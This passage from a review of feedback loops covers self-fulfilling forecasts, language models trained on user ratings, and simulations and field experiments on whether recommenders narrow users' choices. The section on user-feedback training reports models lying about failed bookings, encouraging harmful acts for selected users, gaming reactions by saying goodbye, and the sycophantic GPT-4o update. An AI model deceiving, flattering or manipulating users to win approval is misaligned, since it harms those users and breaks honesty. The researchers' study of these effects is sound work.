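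This is because the expected score of an honest forecast is a convex function of the probabilities, meaning that it curves upward. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that a self-fulfilling forecast lying between others, as 60% does here, can never have the highest score among them. With the logarithmic score, the expected score of an honest forecast is the negative of its entropy, so the highest-scoring self-fulfilling forecast is always the most certain one.

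They also prove that under fairly mild assumptions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never accurate unless it gives some outcome a probability of exactly 0 or 1. In 948 simulated worlds with five possible outcomes, the average distance between the best-scoring forecast and the true probabilities was 0.10. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) also finds that proper scoring rules can reward experts for manipulating outcomes, and constructs a simple class of rules that avoids this in a model with audits.

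Oesterheld and colleagues show that, for questions with two outcomes, a scoring rule can make the best-scoring forecast as close to accurate as desired, if its designer knows a limit on how strongly people respond to forecasts. But the stakes under these rules vary enormously with the probability, so an AI trained on them might forecast much worse near one half than near two thirds. The rules also reward making one particular outcome likely. If the only self-fulfilling forecasts were 10% and 60%, such a rule could favor 60%, the less certain of the two. The preference for certainty therefore depends on the scoring rule. For three or more outcomes, they prove that no proper scoring rule can guarantee this near-perfect accuracy.

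All of this assumes a forecaster that takes its own influence into account. A forecaster that repeatedly retrains on the latest outcomes doesn't do this, and if it settles, it does so on a performatively stable forecast. In the bank example, a first forecast of 50% eventually leads to a forecast of 10%, and a first forecast of 70% leads to one of 90%. The outcome still becomes more certain, but as a by-product of how readers respond. Oesterheld and colleagues consider such forecasters safer because they report accurately and don't choose among self-fulfilling forecasts "for a goal such as decreasing entropy".

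*The Parable of Predict-O-Matic*, a 2019 short story by the AI safety researcher Abram Demski, explores these questions informally. An intern argues that a powerful forecasting machine would have to choose among several self-fulfilling predictions. A mathematician answers that many learning algorithms don't choose at all and may cycle forever.

Rewarding accuracy could also make the world less predictable. Suppose a prediction market puts the chance of a warehouse fire at 10% and pays traders for improving its logarithmic score. A trader who bets on a fire and then starts one gains 3.3 bits. A trader who bets against a fire and then prevents one gains only 0.15 bits, because the market already put the chance of no fire at 90%. A forecaster paid for absolute accuracy profits when events are predictable, but one paid for beating other forecasters can profit from events that only it predicted.

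### Language models trained on user feedback

Developers increasingly train language models on user feedback, such as thumbs-up ratings. A model's replies can influence the users who give those ratings, so training could reward the model for influencing them as well as for giving good answers.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that already had safety training, and repeatedly retrained it on conversations rated by simulated users. Other language models played the users.

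Within a few rounds, the model learned several harmful ways to get good ratings. When a hidden error stopped it from booking a ticket, the model told the user that the booking had succeeded, or tried to talk them out of the trip. In therapy-like conversations, it encouraged drug use, theft or violence if the user wanted it to. When only 2% of the simulated users rewarded this behavior, the model learned to recognize them and gave the others suitable advice. Standard tests for sycophancy (excessive agreement with users) and toxicity often showed little change.

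These cases differ in how far the model changes its environment. The therapy conversations consist of a single reply to a user who already wants approval, so the model is mostly learning what that user likes. In another scenario, users are unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who try it have a good experience in the simulation, which improves their later ratings. The model learned to leave out the risks, and many more users took the harmful action. This is steering, because the model raised its score by changing what users did. But Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the scenario is unrealistic, and they did no experiments with real users.

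Attempts to prevent the behavior had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety data made little difference, even when it was up to 75% of the training data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations often helped, but in the booking scenario the model stopped lying and more often discouraged users from booking, which was harder to detect.

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence from real users of Meta's chatbot. Users give about one message in a thousand a heart, or Love reaction. The researchers trained a model to predict these reactions and used its predictions as one of three rewards for the chatbot, along with helpfulness and safety. They compared three versions of the chatbot in a live test, with at least a million prompts for each.

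| Weight on Love reward | Change in Love reactions | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% |

The chatbot had become more cheerful and had also learned to end conversations. Users often leave a heart when they say goodbye, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. Both versions trained on the Love reward asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original. The version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to users who had typed gibberish.

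Ending a conversation early changes the chatbot's immediate environment, but Han and colleagues interpret the goodbyes as reward hacking, in which a model exploits surface features that accompany approval. The reactions also became slightly less predictable in the simplest sense. As with low click rates, the increase from 0.100% to 0.128% raised their entropy, from 0.0114 to 0.0141 bits.

A similar problem reached the public in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to its ChatGPT model GPT-4o and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the updated model validated users' doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it believes this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.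 Before the release, the update had done well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it.

These cases show models moving toward approval, but not steering users toward predictability, because nobody measured whether users' requests, opinions or choices became less varied. A model can win more approval by learning what people like to hear, without changing them. It would be difficult to measure in real use whether a model is changing people or only learning what they like, since people also adjust to the model. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) cites evidence that users reword their prompts to get better answers and use a model less after seeing it make mistakes.

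The time over which developers measure approval could matter more in the future. Williams and colleagues mostly trained on conversations of one or two turns, which are too short to reveal any incentive to change a user over weeks. When they tried up to ten steps, harmful behavior did not increase significantly, but they attribute this to unstable training and expect better methods to make manipulation more effective.

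Developers have reasons to train models on longer-term outcomes. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. Han and colleagues also want to optimize for longer-term measures, such as whether users come back. Such measures should discourage flattery that people later regret, but they would also reward a model for changing its users in lasting ways that make them easier to satisfy. Training on single replies mostly hides that incentive.

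## How recommender feedback loops narrow behavior in simulation

A recommender can narrow what its users choose even if nothing in its training rewards this, because each new version learns from behavior that earlier versions influenced. Researchers often study this effect with simulated users, since platforms rarely share their records and real experiments are usually too short to follow years of retraining.

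### One turn of the loop

In the simulation by Barlacchi and colleagues, the recommender scores every item for each user and shows the user the 20 highest-scoring items. The user picks something, either from this list or independently, and the program logs the choice. At the end of each simulated month, the program retrains the recommender on the log, which changes the scores and therefore the next lists.

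Suppose a reader picks politics 60% of the time and sport 40% when choosing alone, but takes an app's suggestion half the time. If the app suggests each topic as often as the reader has picked it before, politics stays at about 60%. If it always suggests the topic the reader has picked most, politics rises to 80%, and the entropy of the reader's choices falls from 0.97 to 0.72 bits. The second method narrows the reader's choices because it shows only the top-ranked topic, even though neither method rewards the app for making the reader more predictable.

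Recommenders also pool data from many users, which favors popular items. When an item appears on many lists, more people choose it, and their choices raise its score for other users. Few people choose items that are never listed, so the recommender has little evidence that anyone wants them.

The log doesn't separate choices that reflect a user's taste from choices that the list prompted. Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2018), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, call this algorithmic confounding. It also biases tests of a new recommender on logs from an old one, favoring systems that resemble the old one.

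### Users with fixed tastes

Chaney and colleagues simulated 100 users whose tastes never change. Ten new items arrive each round, and every user picks one item they haven't had before. Users know their own tastes well, but they favor items near the top of the recommender's list. A user will pick the tenth item over the first only if the tenth seems about six times as valuable.

For the first ten rounds, users saw only the newest items, in random order. The researchers then switched on a recommender and retrained it every round for 90 rounds. They tested four common types: one recommends items that are popular overall, one recommends items whose attributes suit the user (content filtering), one recommends items the user's contacts chose (social filtering), and one recommends items that fit patterns in everyone's past choices (matrix factorization). For comparison, they tested a random recommender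 and an ideal one that ranks items by their true value to each user.

To measure homogenization, they paired each user with the user whom the recommender's own model rated as most similar. They calculated the overlap between the two users' items with the same formula as Barlacchi and colleagues, then compared it with the same pair's overlap under the ideal recommender, since people with similar tastes should often choose the same things. With repeated retraining, every recommender except the random one made users more alike than the ideal recommender did. The excess grew with each cycle, with no matching gain in the value users got from their choices. Users who got less value also tended to be more homogenized.

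When Chaney and colleagues trained each recommender only once, after 50 rounds, users became slightly more alike and then returned to the ideal level. This suggests that retraining caused the homogenization, although the start-up period was also longer. In a preliminary trial, they found that reweighting the data to correct for past recommendations could reduce homogenization and increase value to users, which also suggests that confounded data were the cause.

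The result depends on how the researchers paired users. *Simulation as Experiment* (Winecoff, Sun and colleagues, 2021) rebuilt the simulation and at first paired users by their true tastes, a change to one line of code among hundreds. Matrix factorization and content filtering then homogenized users less than the ideal recommender did, probably because the ideal recommender sends people with similar tastes to the same items, while Chaney and colleagues' method picks out pairs whom the actual recommender treats alike. But Chaney and colleagues also compared users paired at random. All the recommenders except the random one still made these users more alike than the ideal one did, and the popularity recommender had the largest effect. The evidence that the loop makes the population as a whole more alike is therefore stronger than the evidence that it makes similar users too similar.

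Winecoff and colleagues describe a simulation by Aridor and colleagues in which recommendations kept individual users' choices from narrowing but made users more similar to each other.

### The diversity paradox

Other studies have found that recommenders widen each person's choices while concentrating those of the population. Researchers call this the diversity paradox, though the two effects are compatible. Suppose ten people each read a different magazine, and a recommender leads all of them to add the same two bestsellers. Each person now reads three magazines instead of one, but the two bestsellers account for two thirds of all reading.

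Barlacchi and colleagues investigated the paradox by varying the adoption rate, the probability that a user picks from the recommended list instead of choosing independently. They tested rates of 0, 20%, 50%, 80% and 100%. The Amazon data covered 1,021 users and 1,448 items, and the Last.fm data covered 366 users and 9,254 artists. They trained on several months of real records, then simulated 24 more months, running each setting five times. Each user consumed as many items per day as in the real data, so only their choice of items could change.

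They tested eight recommenders. Six learned only from records of who had consumed what. These ranged from ItemKNN, which suggests items that often occur alongside a user's past choices, to neural networks that represent users and items as a graph. The other two, DeepFM and DCN-V2, also used information about users and items, such as a user's age or a product's category.

A user who chose independently picked from a set of candidates. Of these, 40% were popular with everyone, 40% were the user's own most frequent choices, and 20% were random items that the user had never tried. The probability of picking an item was proportional to exp(*V*/τ), where τ sets how much the user explores and

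*V* = *c* + *G* log(1 + *s*) + λ/(1 + *s*) + noise

*s* is the item's popularity, *c* is the user's average number of interactions, *G* is the Gini coefficient of the user's past choices, and λ sets a bonus for rare items. Since *c* is the same for every item, it doesn't affect the choice. Apart from the noise, the remaining terms favor items according to their popularity, so a user's particular tastes matter only through the candidate set. The model also has its own feedback loop, in which a user's frequent choices keep returning as candidates. As those choices become more concentrated, *G* rises and popular items become more attractive.

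The table compares the effect of raising adoption, measured at the end of the 24 months, with the change over time when adoption stays fixed.

| Measure | More adoption, Amazon | More adoption, Last.fm | Over time, Amazon | Over time, Last.fm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual diversity | Changes little or rises | Rises sharply | Falls | Falls |
| Collective diversity | Mostly falls | Changes little | Falls, but ever more slowly | Falls, but ever more slowly |
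| Similarity between users | More than doubles with three recommenders | Rises by at most about 15% | Rises markedly | Falls slightly |

SpectralCF, one of the graph-based recommenders, changed collective diversity the most. On the Amazon data, the collective Gini coefficient rose from 0.71 with no adoption to 0.95 with full adoption. In a sample of items, coffee sold 36% more at 80% adoption than at 20%. Every other item sold less, and sales of electrical outlets fell 86%.

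Of the eight recommenders, only SpectralCF, DCN-V2 and BPR (a form of matrix factorization) more than doubled the similarity between Amazon users. In accuracy tests before the simulated loop began, these three recommended just 1.7%, 4.1% and 7.5% of the catalog, respectively, while the other five each recommended at least 39%. Much of the homogenization may therefore come from recommenders that already offered nearly everyone the same few items, with retraining adding to the effect.

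Individual diversity can rise with adoption and still fall over time. Suppose the average individual Gini coefficient rises from 0.4 to 0.6 over two years without recommendations, and from 0.2 to 0.4 with them. Both groups' habits have narrowed, but those of the users with recommendations are still more varied at the end. Barlacchi and colleagues found this kind of pattern with every recommender. They conclude that the paradox largely comes from comparing users at a single point in time, and that the feedback loop gradually narrows individual consumption.

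However, individual diversity fell at every adoption rate, including zero, where users ignore the recommendations, so the fall is not evidence that the recommender caused narrowing. Compared with the zero-adoption runs, recommendations left individual choices more varied on Last.fm and had little effect on Amazon. The narrowing without recommendations must come from the model of independent choice, the way the researchers measured diversity, or both.

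Part of the measured narrowing can come from the Gini coefficient itself if it covers each user's whole history up to a given month. Suppose a listener always gives half their plays to one favorite artist and splits the rest evenly among 50 others. After ten plays, the listener might have heard the favorite five times and five other artists once each, for a coefficient of 0.33. After thousands of plays, it would be about 0.48, although the listener's habits have not changed.

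The greater variety that comes with adopting a recommender can also be misleading, because with SpectralCF on Last.fm, listeners mainly spread their plays more evenly over music they already knew. ItemKNN, however, brought new listeners to less popular items.

Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025) had instead concluded, in *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*, that the feedback loop increases individual diversity. They used an earlier version of the simulation, with 2,191 Amazon users and seven recommenders. Between zero and full adoption, the average individual Gini coefficient fell by 11% to 35%, depending on the recommender. Most of the increase in diversity came from medium and heavy buyers, while the lightest 10% hardly changed.

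The effect on similarity between users varied even more, from a rise of as much as 110% with LightGCN to a fall of up to 33% with NeuMF, the most accurate recommender in the test. LightGCN recommended only the 20 most popular items, enough to fill everyone's list. BPR and SpectralCF made users only moderately more alike in this version, but were among the recommenders that made users most alike in the later one, which used a different sample of Amazon users and a different retraining schedule. These differences make it hard to say how much a given type of recommender would make real customers more alike.

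Newer simulations replace the formula for user choice. *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (2026) simulates users with language models that have personas and memories. *EchoTrace* (2026) combines recommended items with items from each user's real activity to create a simulated history. Both approaches may be more realistic, but the first depends on language models responding as people would, and the second on users accepting the recommendations the program adds to their histories.

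### When narrower choices are easier to predict

A higher Gini coefficient doesn't always mean more predictable choices. A reader who divides their time evenly between two topics has a coefficient of 0 and an entropy of 1 bit. If they later spend 46% of their time on one topic and 6% on each of nine others, the coefficient rises to 0.36, which counts as less diversity. But the entropy also rises, to 2.71 bits, because their time is now spread over ten topics instead of two.

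The recommendation list itself can also make a user's choices predictable. In Barlacchi and colleagues' simulation, a user who always follows the recommender picks from 20 items, with probabilities set by the recommender's scores. The entropy of that choice can't exceed 4.32 bits, however broad the user's tastes are. The platform can predict the user well because it controls the options, and it could lose much of this advantage if the user stopped following the list. This would count as drift only if the user's choices stayed more predictable afterwards.

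### When preferences themselves move

*Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) models a user whose tastes change in response to recommendations. The user has an interest μ in each item and clicks on it with probability 1/(1 + e^−μ). An interest of 0 gives a 50% chance of a click, 2 gives 88%, and 4 gives 98%. Clicking changes the interest by a small step δ, and not clicking changes it by the same amount in the opposite direction.

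If δ is positive, clicks increase interest. At an interest of 2, the user usually clicks, so each appearance of the item raises interest by 0.76δ on average. At −2, the user usually doesn't click, and interest falls by the same amount on average. Interest therefore tends to move further from zero. If δ is negative, clicks reduce interest, and it tends to move back toward zero.

An interest is strongly degenerate if it moves further and further from its starting point without limit and does not return. Jiang and colleagues prove that this will happen to an item that the platform keeps showing forever, under three main conditions:

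- Above some threshold, the interest always has a chance of rising, and below it, a chance of falling.
- No single step exceeds a fixed size.
- At sufficiently extreme levels, the average step is away from the middle by at least a fixed amount.

The first condition, with a technical assumption about continuity, is enough for weak degeneracy, in which the interest reaches any distance from its starting point but may come back. This is a weak requirement, because even an interest that tends to return to the middle can eventually reach a distant extreme by chance.

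In the main simulation, five recommenders each showed a user 5 out of 100 items at every step, for 5,000 steps. With every recommender except the random one, both the recommendations and the user's strongest interests quickly narrowed to five items. Random recommendations also pushed interests toward extremes, but much more slowly. The tendency toward extremes therefore comes from the assumptions about the user, while the recommender affects how fast it happens and which items benefit. To avoid these extremes, a platform would have to limit how many times it shows each such item, which requires a steady supply of new items.

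In this model, more extreme interests make the user more predictable. The entropy of click-or-no-click is 1 bit at an interest of 0, 0.53 bits at 2 and 0.13 bits at 4. The model also contains the incentive Russell describes, since the best way to maximize clicks in the long run is to always choose the items with the largest positive δ. The recommender that did this changed interests fastest, but it was given δ in advance. Two ordinary learning algorithms, which estimated only how often the user clicked on each item, changed interests more slowly. These algorithms still pushed interests toward extremes, as a by-product of showing what the user already clicked on.

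*Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* assumes instead that people come to like whatever they are shown. Each item and each user's taste is a point in the same space. After every recommendation, the user's taste moves part of the way toward the recommended item, whether or not the user liked it, and these moves become smaller over time. The recommender estimates each user's taste as if it were fixed, and recommends an item with probability proportional to exp(*a* × estimated rating). With a larger *a*, it recommends the items with the highest estimated ratings more often.

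If *a* is less than 2/‖*W*‖², where ‖*W*‖ measures the overall size of the table of item attributes, tastes can settle at only one point, so a user's original taste makes no difference in the long run. As *a* becomes very large, the possible endpoints approach single items, or averages of items that tie for the highest rating. In an example with three items, users with three different starting tastes all ended up at the same point when *a* was 7, but at different points when it was 8. The formula guarantees a single endpoint in this example only when *a* is below 1, so it is very conservative.

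In this model, more varied recommendations, often proposed as a remedy for narrowing, make all users alike. If users see every item equally often, their tastes all end up at the average of the items. Stronger personalization can keep users different, but it draws each one toward a single item. Both results depend on the assumption that people come to like what they are shown. If people instead grew tired of items they saw often, repeated recommendations could push their tastes away from those items.

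The recommender can also make users' tastes more alike because its descriptions of them are too limited. In a simulation with 100 users, about 70 came to prefer the same item. When the descriptions allowed the model to fit a population of identical users exactly, all 100 did. The recommender could then estimate their tastes accurately because those tastes had become simple enough for its model, although its training had never rewarded it for changing them.

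A user's ratings are just as random after their taste has settled on one item as before, because the model adds noise of constant variance to every rating. For a single user, the lowest prediction error the recommender can reach is therefore the same as if the user's taste had never changed.

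## What studies of real recommender users show

Simulations depend on assumptions about how people respond to recommendations, and only studies of real users can check those assumptions. In the most reliable studies, researchers randomly assign people to different recommenders, so that later differences between the groups come from the recommenders. These experiments show that recommenders change what people choose and, in one case, what they think about politics. They provide much less evidence on Russell's claim, because few measured anything close to how predictable users were. They mostly measured how varied people's choices were, how much users differed from one another, or what users believed.

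### Podcasts on Spotify

*The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment that measured the entropy of people's choices. It covered 852,937 paying Spotify users in 17 countries for two weeks in spring 2019, none of whom had played a podcast on the service before. Each user saw a shelf of ten suggested podcasts near the top of the app's home page. For one group, a neural network picked the podcasts based on each person's music listening and demographics. The other group saw the ten most popular podcasts among users of the same gender, age group and country.

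Personalization raised the number of podcasts streamed per user by 28.9%. Holtz and colleagues calculated the entropy of each user's streams across 13 categories, such as comedy and true crime. Among people who streamed at least one podcast, average entropy was 11.5% lower in the personalized group. These listeners also became less alike. The measure of how far each person's mix of categories was from the average rose by 6%, from 0.710 to 0.753. The same change can produce both results. If two people each split their time between comedy and news, and then one switches to only comedy and the other to only news, each hears less variety and they have less in common.

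The 11.5% figure leaves out people who streamed nothing, whose entropy counts as zero. When Holtz and colleagues included them, personalization raised average entropy by 21%, because it led more people to try a podcast. Leaving them out makes the comparison no longer random, since personalization affected who became a listener. The researchers therefore also estimated that personalization lowered entropy by about 0.1 bits among people who would have streamed a podcast in either group.

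Even that fall may not mean that people's interests narrowed. A podcast can have several category tags, and Holtz and colleagues divided each stream evenly among them. Someone who plays only one podcast therefore has an entropy of 1 bit if it is tagged as both comedy and education, but zero if it is tagged only as comedy. They could not tell how much of the fall came from people playing podcasts with fewer tags.

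Holtz and colleagues also compared streams by where they began. In the personalized group, entropy was 17.7% lower for streams that began on the home page and 3.3% lower for those that began elsewhere in the app, where the experiment changed nothing. This suggests that some of the effect carried over beyond the shelf, although people may just have searched for shows they had seen there. Holtz and colleagues mention a similar result from Claussen and colleagues, who found that personalization on a news website narrowed what individuals read, even in sections that were not personalized.

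After the experiment ended, the differences between the two Spotify groups shrank quickly, and some disappeared. In late May, Spotify gave everyone the personalized shelf, so later data can't show how long the effects would have lasted. The experiment also could not test a feedback loop, because Spotify chose the recommendations in advance and did not update them.

### Sales and viewing across a whole platform

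Lee and Hosanagar (2017), in *How Do Recommender Systems Affect Sales Diversity?*, compared showing shoppers recommendations with showing them none. For two weeks in August 2013, a large retailer's Canadian website showed some visitors products that people had viewed along with the current item, others products that people had bought along with it, and the rest no recommendations. Of the 1,138,238 visitors in the data, 16,774 bought something. The retailer retrained the recommenders every three days, so a feedback loop had a little time to develop.

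Both types of recommendation concentrated sales in fewer kinds of product, as measured by the Gini coefficient, and the type based on purchases had the larger effect. Niche products sold more with recommendations than without, but popular products gained even more, so the niche products' share of sales fell. Recommendations led people to kinds of product that were new to them, but they led similar shoppers to the same ones.

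The variety of each person's purchases did not clearly change, but the measure could hardly have detected it if it had. The measure counted every category where a visitor had bought nothing, and the average buyer made only about 2.5 purchases, so the average individual coefficient was about 0.998 in every group, close to its maximum of 1.

*Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest and most recent of these experiments, which followed 8,559,252 Netflix subscribers for 60 days in early 2025. One group kept the version of the recommender that Netflix was using at the start, while the other received every improvement the company released during the experiment. Both groups had personalized home pages, so the experiment measures the effect of improving an already advanced recommender. About 80% of viewing on Netflix comes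 from recommendations, so these improvements could have a large effect on what people watch.

The improved recommender increased total viewing and made subscribers rely more on recommendations. It also shifted viewing from the most popular titles to moderately popular ones, with little effect on the most obscure. This is the opposite of the concentration that many simulations produce.

Aridor and colleagues explain the result with a model in which the recommender suggests the title each person would like best if it can identify it, and a blockbuster if it can't. Suppose that out of 100 subscribers, 50 would most enjoy a blockbuster, 40 a moderately popular film and 10 an obscure one. An older recommender identifies 24 of the 40 subscribers who prefer the moderately popular film and 2 of the 10 who prefer the obscure one, so it suggests the blockbuster to the other 74. A better one identifies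 32 and 3, and suggests the blockbuster to 65. The moderately popular film gains most because it has enough viewers for the system to learn who likes it, and enough potential viewers for this learning to matter.

If this model is right, Netflix's recommender increased viewing by learning subscribers' tastes better, while the tastes themselves stayed the same. But the experiment measured how viewing was spread over titles, not whether each subscriber's choices became more or less predictable, so it does not rule out changes in taste. All of the researchers worked at Netflix during the project.

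*A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) describes another large comparison at the online furniture retailer Wayfair, which showed its own recommendations to 95% of customers and popular products to the other 5%. The company's recommendations made searches and sales more varied overall. The table shows that these experiments compared recommenders with very different alternatives.

| Platform | Recommendations tested | Alternative | Effect on all users' choices combined |
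|---|---|---|---|
| Canadian retailer | Items viewed or bought together | No recommendations | More concentrated |
| Spotify | Personalized podcasts | Podcasts popular in the user's demographic group | Less concentrated |
| Wayfair | The company's own recommendations | Popular products | More varied |
| Netflix | Continually improved system | System frozen at the start | Shifted from the most popular titles to moderately popular ones |

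These results don't necessarily conflict. A recommender can concentrate sales compared with having no recommendations and still spread them more widely than a list of bestsellers. On Spotify, for example, the Gini coefficient for the 1,000 most popular podcasts was 0.692 in a control group shown a popularity list, and personalization reduced it to 0.642.

How much a recommender concentrates viewing also depends on its algorithm. Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2025), in *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, built a statistical model of the choices of two million Netflix users and estimated what would happen if the company replaced its recommender. They measured concentration by summing the squares of each title's share of viewing. Recommending the most popular titles would raise this index by 42.5%, and matrix factorization, which Netflix used about ten years earlier, would raise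 it by 37.5%. These figures are estimates from a model, although Zielnicki and colleagues checked its predictions of how viewers switch between titles against a randomized experiment. The estimates suggest that simulations built on matrix factorization, such as some by Chaney and colleagues, could exaggerate how much current systems concentrate choices.

None of these experiments shows that recommendations change people's tastes, since people may choose differently just because they have learned more about their options. *The Informational Role of Online Recommendations* (2022) reports an experiment on MovieLens, a film recommendation site run by the University of Minnesota. Recommending a film made people more likely to watch it than simply showing it to them did. It also changed their beliefs about the film and led them to look for more information.

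### A feedback loop on a video platform

An experiment on a short-video app gives more direct evidence that a live recommender responds to data its own recommendations produced. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a campaign to get people to use the app less at night. Between 1 and 5 a.m., for a randomly chosen group only, the platform gave a ranking boost to videos in which celebrities encouraged viewers to rest.

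During the campaign week, people in this group used the app 14.75% more late at night than the control group did, and 2.18% more overall. Their usage remained higher for several weeks after the platform stopped promoting the videos.

Luo and colleagues explain this as the recommender correcting a mistake. It had underestimated how much some users liked celebrity content, so it rarely showed them any and got little evidence that it was wrong. The campaign produced that evidence, and the recommender then showed more related content. The same feedback loop narrows choices in simulations, but here the campaign introduced, from outside the loop, a kind of content the recommender had neglected.

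Another possible explanation is that the campaign gave people a new taste for celebrity videos. Luo and colleagues argue that neither persuasion nor novelty is the main explanation, citing what the recommender showed after the campaign and which users responded most. Either way, the experiment shows that a week of unusual recommendations can have effects that last for weeks. An experiment with fixed recommendations, like the one on Spotify, would miss any effect that depends on the system learning from its users. Luo and colleagues measured usage and the content of feeds, not predictability.

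### Political attitudes on Facebook, Instagram and X

Russell's most striking examples concern politics. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) describes an experiment during the 2020 US election in which Guess and colleagues, working with Meta, switched some Facebook and Instagram users from the usual algorithmic feed to one that showed the newest posts first. The switch substantially changed the political content they saw and reduced their use of the platforms, but it had no detectable effect on their political attitudes or polarization. Nyhan and colleagues reduced the amount of content from like-minded sources in people's feeds and also found no measurable change in attitudes.

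These results could mean that feed algorithms don't influence political attitudes, or that turning them off doesn't undo any influence they already had. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) could examine both possibilities in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* because in 2023 X let users choose between an algorithmic and a chronological feed. They paid US users to stay on a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the final survey. About a quarter of participants had been using the chronological feed before the experiment.

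Among these people, those who switched to the algorithmic feed used X more and became more conservative in their views on policy and current events. On an index that combined these views, the difference was 0.12 standard deviations, roughly enough to move someone from the 50th to the 55th percentile. They were 7.4 percentage points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, and 5.5 points more likely to consider the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Their party identification did not change significantly, and neither did their affective polarization, which is the gap between how warmly people feel toward their own party and toward the other.

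Among people who had started on the algorithmic feed, switching to the chronological one had no comparable effect on attitudes. Gauthier and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the accounts that people followed. The algorithm promoted conservative content, and some users responded by following conservative activists. Those accounts would still appear in a chronological feed, so turning off the algorithm did not give people the feed they would have had if they had never used it. The same could be true on Facebook and Instagram, so the 2020 results don't rule out earlier influence by the algorithms there.

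The X experiment is good evidence that a recommender can change some political attitudes within weeks, but it does not show the pattern Russell describes. Attitudes moved in a conservative direction on average, which isn't the same as each person moving toward their own extreme. People also used X more, but the experiment does not show that they did so because their views had changed, or that their clicks became easier to predict.

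### Following users over time

In *Analysis and Modeling of Behavioral Changes in a News Service*, Sonoda, Toriumi and colleagues (2018) examined the reading of 1,037 people who joined the Japanese news service Nikkei in May 2017. They grouped articles into topics by shared readership. The average entropy of people's reading fell from 0.718 in the first ten days of June to 0.619 in a ten-day period in July, a drop of about 14%. The study had no control group, which makes this change much harder to interpret.

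Sonoda and colleagues suspected that the site's ranking of articles contributed to this fall, but they had no comparison group of readers without such a ranking. They also describe the changes as happening "prior to recommendation", because they aimed partly to help design a future recommender. New subscribers may explore a site at first and then settle on what interests them. Of the 1,037 readers, 355 became more varied in their reading.

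The number of articles someone reads also affects this measure. A person equally interested in two topics has an entropy of zero after reading one article and an average of 0.5 bits after reading two. The average gets close to 1 bit only after many articles. If the new subscribers read less in July than in June, their measured entropy could have fallen without any change in their interests.

According to Rystrøm (2023), in *An Offer you Cannot Refuse?*, an earlier study of MovieLens by Nguyen and colleagues found that the variety of films users were exposed to declined slightly over time, but less so among users who followed the recommendations. Without data on the users who didn't follow them, the decline might have looked like an effect of the recommender. But users chose whether to follow the recommendations, so the two groups may have differed from the start.

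Rystrøm's own study tests an idea close to Russell's, from the writer Shoshana Zuboff. She argues that companies profit from predicting their customers and that the surest way to predict behavior is to shape it. If she is right, Amazon's book recommendations should have made it harder over time for customers to change their preferences.

To test this, Rystrøm used a measure called Barrier-to-Exit. Each customer gets a preference score for each category of book, such as thrillers, in each period. The score is based on their ratings and how well the books they rated fit the category. A customer's preference counts as changed when this score goes from unusually high to unusually low compared with their recent average. The barrier is the sum of the scores in between, so if someone's score for thrillers passes through 8, 6 and 5 on the way down, the barrier is 19.

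Among 50,626 customers who changed preferences between 1998 and 2018, the barrier rose significantly over time, even after Rystrøm adjusted for how many books people rated. But Amazon's catalog and customers also changed greatly in those 20 years, and the study had no comparison group without the recommender. The data include people's ratings but not the recommendations they saw. The measure also leaves out anyone who never changed preferences, which would include anyone the recommender had completely prevented from changing. Rystrøm acknowledges several of these problems, including the unusual sample and doubts about what the barrier measures. A higher barrier could make customers more predictable, but the study did not test how predictable they were.

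### Why the results differ

The length of a study can determine whether it finds narrowing. *Counting How the Seconds Count* (2025) analyzes the browsing histories of TikTok users, who saw about 36,000 videos each on average. On any one day, people spent much of their time on a few topics. But those topics kept changing, so over six months people spent only 22% of their time on their top five. A short study could therefore find narrowing that later disappears, or miss narrowing that takes years to develop.

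Researchers also measure variety in different ways, which can change what they find. In Zielnicki and colleagues' model of Netflix, recommending only popular titles raised the index based on squared shares by 42.5% but lowered the Gini coefficient by 0.1%. That index depends mostly on the biggest titles, while the Gini coefficient measures inequality across the whole catalog. Holtz and colleagues think their results differ from Lee and Hosanagar's partly because they measured the kinds of content people chose, while earlier work mostly measured how sales were distributed across products.

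Another problem is that people who see a recommendation often differ from those who don't. Zielnicki and colleagues compared how likely people were to watch a title that Netflix recommended to them with how likely an average user was to watch it without a recommendation. They estimate that 51.3% of the difference arose because Netflix picked people who were more likely to watch the title anyway. Another 6.8% came from the effect a recommendation would have on an average person, and 41.9% from the stronger response of the people Netflix targeted. A simple comparison of the two groups would therefore make recommendations look about twice as effective as they are.

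Anderson and colleagues studied music listening on Spotify. As Holtz and colleagues describe the study, people's listening was more varied when they chose the music themselves than when an algorithm chose it, and people whose listening became more varied over time moved away from algorithmic listening. This could be because algorithms narrow people's listening or because people who want variety look for it themselves.

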